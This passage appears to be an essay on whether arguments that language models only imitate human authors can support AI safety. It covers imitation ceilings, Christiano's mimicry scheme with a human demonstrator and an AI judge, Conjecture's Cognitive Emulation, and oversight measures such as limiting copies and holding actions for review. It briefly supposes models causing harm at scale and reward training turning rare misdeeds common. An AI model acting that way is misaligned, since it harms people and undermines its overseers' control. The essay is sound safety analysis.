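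*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that institutions such as companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. When someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but any thinking by the company as a whole had to happen beforehand, perhaps over months or years. This slowness gives other people time to object. A model that produced an institution's documents in minutes would copy its output without the delay, so the institution's record would be evidence about a much slower actor than the model.

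### Two imaginary authors

The scribe is by definition the writer whose probabilities the training text supplies, so a perfect next-token predictor does what the scribe would do in every situation, and $\delta$ is 0.

But this holds for any text, including Stockfish's games and Yudkowsky's list of primes, so "no better than the scribe" rules nothing out. The scribe also has no record of conduct.

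The only way to observe the scribe is to run the model. Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and sees no harmful act. If the true rate were above about 3 in a million, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%. That is useful to know, but it still allows about 3,000 harmful acts in a billion conversations, and it applies only to situations like those in the tests. The argument also relies on testing, so it would work just as well for a system that had never imitated anyone.

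Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a different imaginary author in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a user could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but he thought the model might extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever answered that predicting people's words well means understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind them.

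This is a plausible account of skill a modest distance beyond the training data, but it provides even less basis for a safety argument than the scribe does. A user can prompt a model for wisdom, but the training data contain no record of how somebody "with far greater mental ability than the rest of us" treats the people who get in the way.

A safety argument based on history should name people whose conduct is on record. Of the five candidates, the individual author, given all the time they took to write, is the best choice for arguments about conduct, because the evidence about individuals is the strongest and already includes slow, deliberate work. The size of $\delta$ then has to be measured. For finished text, it will be large wherever the author knew something that the page doesn't show.

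### Libraries, markets and "human-level"

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that neither the model nor what it imitates is a single mind.

In this account, a language model is like a market price. A price sums up what thousands of producers and buyers know, and a shopper can use it without understanding how anyone makes the goods. The summary is lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the details from it. A language model is a lossy summary of an enormous body of writing, and people can also rearrange that writing and put it to new uses. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi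 (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

Farrell's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* applies this view to Zhang and colleagues' chess models. On Farrell's reading, a model that plays better than every player in its data has extracted knowledge the players already had as a group, and its better play isn't a sign that it is becoming a reasoner in its own right.

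On this view, asking whether a model has reached human level is a bit like asking whether a library has, since a library holds more than any reader knows but can't do what a child can. The phrase "human level" also leaves unclear which humans are meant. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) borrows the economic historian Brad DeLong's term "anthology intelligence" for what people become when markets, bureaucracy and democracy let them use their accumulated knowledge together. An author who spends months on a paper already draws on this collective knowledge through libraries, colleagues and statistical software. The unaided individual in the human ceiling argument wrote very little of the training data.

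If a language model resembles a market, the fact that no contributor would do something is weak evidence that the whole system won't. The 2008 financial crisis didn't require anyone to want it. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the crisis built up.

Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be most accurate in the situations most common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. *AI as social technology* adds that a model may give no sign that it is in a rare or new situation. By contrast, the imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem asks for help when its candidate models disagree.

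The cultural view is less convincing about what the systems can do. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues argued that only real agents can act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They thought existing AI systems were very far from this. A coding agent already does some of this when it runs a program, sees it fail and tries another approach. *AI as social technology* still calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

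### A team's months in half an hour

Even if there is a ceiling on the skill shown in each document, the whole system may achieve more. Bostrom's definitions of two kinds of superintelligence help to show the difference. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

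The invented team spends 500 hours of work on a paper. If a model produced papers of the same quality in half an hour each, it would be 1,000 times as fast as one person. Running day and night, 10,000 copies would do as much work as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks. Each paper would stay within a ceiling set at the level of the team, but the system would easily be superhuman in speed and would have enough copies for a collective superintelligence.

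Whether it would perform like one is less certain. *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective does best on tasks that split into parts, and that its members must spend effort communicating. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only slightly sooner than one. Groups also benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but 10,000 copies of one model may have little of that variety. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter argued that the number of significant scientific advances had stayed roughly constant since 1800 while the number of scientists grew more than a thousandfold. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Either explanation would limit what many good papers could achieve, as would the time spent waiting for experiments.

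Those 10,000 copies would finish 480,000 papers a day, so if human teams did something seriously harmful in one paper out of a million, copies that imitated them perfectly would do it about every two days. The failures might not come one at a time, because copies of a model can react to the same unusual input in the same way. The historical record of human conduct comes from people who had roughly equal abilities, acted at roughly the same speed and could stop one another. A safety argument that names a team should therefore also specify how many copies will run, how fast, and who can interrupt them.

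### Changing the training data

One remedy is to record identified people as they type, so that the person typing is the true demonstrator. The recordings would include everything on their screens and every key they pressed, so the model would receive most of what they saw. Because the people are known, they could also answer queries when the model was uncertain, as Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires. Labels on the recordings would let a user choose whom the model imitates.

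Recording people as they write a trillion words would be very expensive. It would take four million people a year, each writing 1,000 words a day for 250 days. They would have to accept close surveillance of their work, and the recordings would still miss any thinking they did away from it. A developer could avoid most of the expense by training on ordinary text first and on recordings afterwards. But the model would then start the second stage with knowledge and habits learned from the scribe, and training on the recordings would have to correct them.

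An easier option is to train only on ordinary text that one person wrote without revising it. This excludes most books, journals and good Wikipedia articles. In the editor example, it would cut the share of error-free arguments to 36%. It would also remove much of the restraint in the data, since Farrell and colleagues count editors, peer review and libel law among the institutions that tempered the effects of print.

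Dropping revised and jointly written text would gain the developer little, because two problems would remain. A model predicting someone's quick comment about last night's dinner doesn't know what was on the table, as the writer does. Training on a single author's plain record, such as Brahe's journal, can also reward predictions better than the author could make.

The remaining choice is to accept that the model may write as well as an organisation and to argue for safety at that level. This needs no new training data, but the premises about conduct are weaker, as empires and arms races suggest. The argument would also depend on keeping the conditions that made organisations tolerable. Companies behave as they do partly because auditors, courts and competitors watch them. A developer could reproduce some of this oversight by limiting the number of copies, holding important actions for review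 and letting outsiders inspect the results. Each measure would reduce the speed that makes the model worth running.

### Writing so that a machine can follow

Christiano has proposed changing what the demonstrator does. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human called Hugh teaches a task to an AI called Arthur, with a second AI, Eva, as the judge:

1. Hugh does the task properly, but in a way that he hopes Eva will mistake for Arthur's.
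2. Arthur makes its own attempt and tries to pass for Hugh.
3. Eva guesses which attempt came from whom. Arthur loses a point if the guess is right and gains one if it's wrong.

Arthur and Hugh both adjust until Eva can't tell them apart or someone gets stuck. Arthur pursues only Eva's verdict, not the outcome of the task, so Hugh does all the planning about the outside world. Hugh is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so taking one would give Arthur away if Eva could recognise it as catastrophic.

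For a scientific paper, the scheme would encourage Hugh to write in an order that a machine could follow. He might write down the measurements and his reasons before drafting the abstract, because an abstract that depended on knowledge Arthur lacked would make it possible to tell the two of them apart.

After training, the system usually acts without Hugh. Now and then it pauses to give Hugh time to study the situation, consult AI assistants and choose an action without seeing Arthur's. The demonstrator is therefore a real person who deliberates at length and whose circumstances somebody can record, so he is close to the best candidate in the table.

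The procedure limits Arthur's skill, because Arthur learns only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, a system with only their shared abilities can't move at all. The procedure also takes a lot of human labour. To get further, Christiano would use bootstrapping, in which the systems trained so far help to train stronger ones. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* expresses more doubt about how often this would work.

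Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match the human, the result depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach. The scheme responds to this problem, which finished text makes worse because a model may have to report a finding without running the study. The obvious fallback is to have the system maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. Christiano calls this sensible but wanted to avoid some of the problems with maximising.

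Researchers may already be doing a version of this by accident. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that researchers concentrate on tasks that available systems can do using methods they can imitate. Training on written-out reasoning fits that description, because it gives the model steps small enough to copy. But the steps, whether written by people or models, weren't meant to make a safety argument possible, and nobody is ready to take over as Hugh is.

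### Human limits by design

A developer could also try to build the ceiling into the system. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It would reproduce the logic of human thinking without simulating a brain. Conjecture's test for success is whether one can replace the people in any organisation with these systems without drastically changing how the organisation behaves.

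The reason for staying within human abilities is that laws and institutions assume them. Conjecture claims that people know fairly well where human thinking works acceptably and how it fails, not that humans are especially safe. To keep a system inside that range, its builders would minimize the computation that nobody understands and keep track of where it occurs. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds that they would use language models sparingly, for specific tasks, and avoid autonomous agents and swarms. Avoiding swarms matters because human-level skill alone wouldn't prevent the 10,000 copies.

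In terms of the inequality, the proposal aims to make $\delta$ small enough to inspect one reasoning step at a time, which finished text doesn't allow. But outsiders had little to check, because Conjecture shared few technical details, on the grounds that most other developers were racing towards powerful AI. Conjecture also accepted that this path was slower and that the systems would be less powerful than superintelligence. It compared them to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed much specialised human work and was far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero. A malicious or careless user could still do serious harm with Conjecture's systems.

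One commenter disputed the claim that people know how to build safe systems out of human-level parts, citing corporations, including those racing to build AI, as a counterexample. This is a good objection to the swap test, because a company that behaves badly with human staff would pass the test if it behaved just as badly with machines.

Conjecture later looked for partners for *Tactics*, a product that lets users review every step of an automated process and that Conjecture called the foundation of cognitive emulation. Reviewing steps can catch mistakes, but it's a much weaker guarantee than a limit on what the system can do.

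### Models that also learn from reward

None of these remedies describes the leading models, because training by trial and reward has no demonstrator. Its results sometimes go beyond what individuals can do, as when OpenAI's model solved the open mathematical problem in May 2026.

That success doesn't show what imitation alone could have achieved. If a purely predictive model would find a proof once in 22,000 attempts, reward training could make that proof its usual answer, even under the tighter limit in the simulated-teacher experiment. If the model would never find the proof, the reward has added something new. The proof looks the same in both cases, so only testing the model from before reward training could distinguish them.

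A limit loose enough to let training make rare proofs common also lets it make rare misdeeds common, if the reward happens to favour them. So even a convincing safety argument about the predictive model would have to be made again for the model that people use.

Human demonstrators are also playing a smaller part in training. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that AIs already produced most of the data for reinforcement learning, while people supplied the judgements behind the reward. He imagined human teachers collaborating with AI and doing 1% of the teaching. DeepSeek's smaller models learned their reasoning from R1, and human history provides no evidence about how R1 behaves. Before arguing from human conduct about a model trained partly on such text, a developer would have to find out how much of the model's training text humans wrote.
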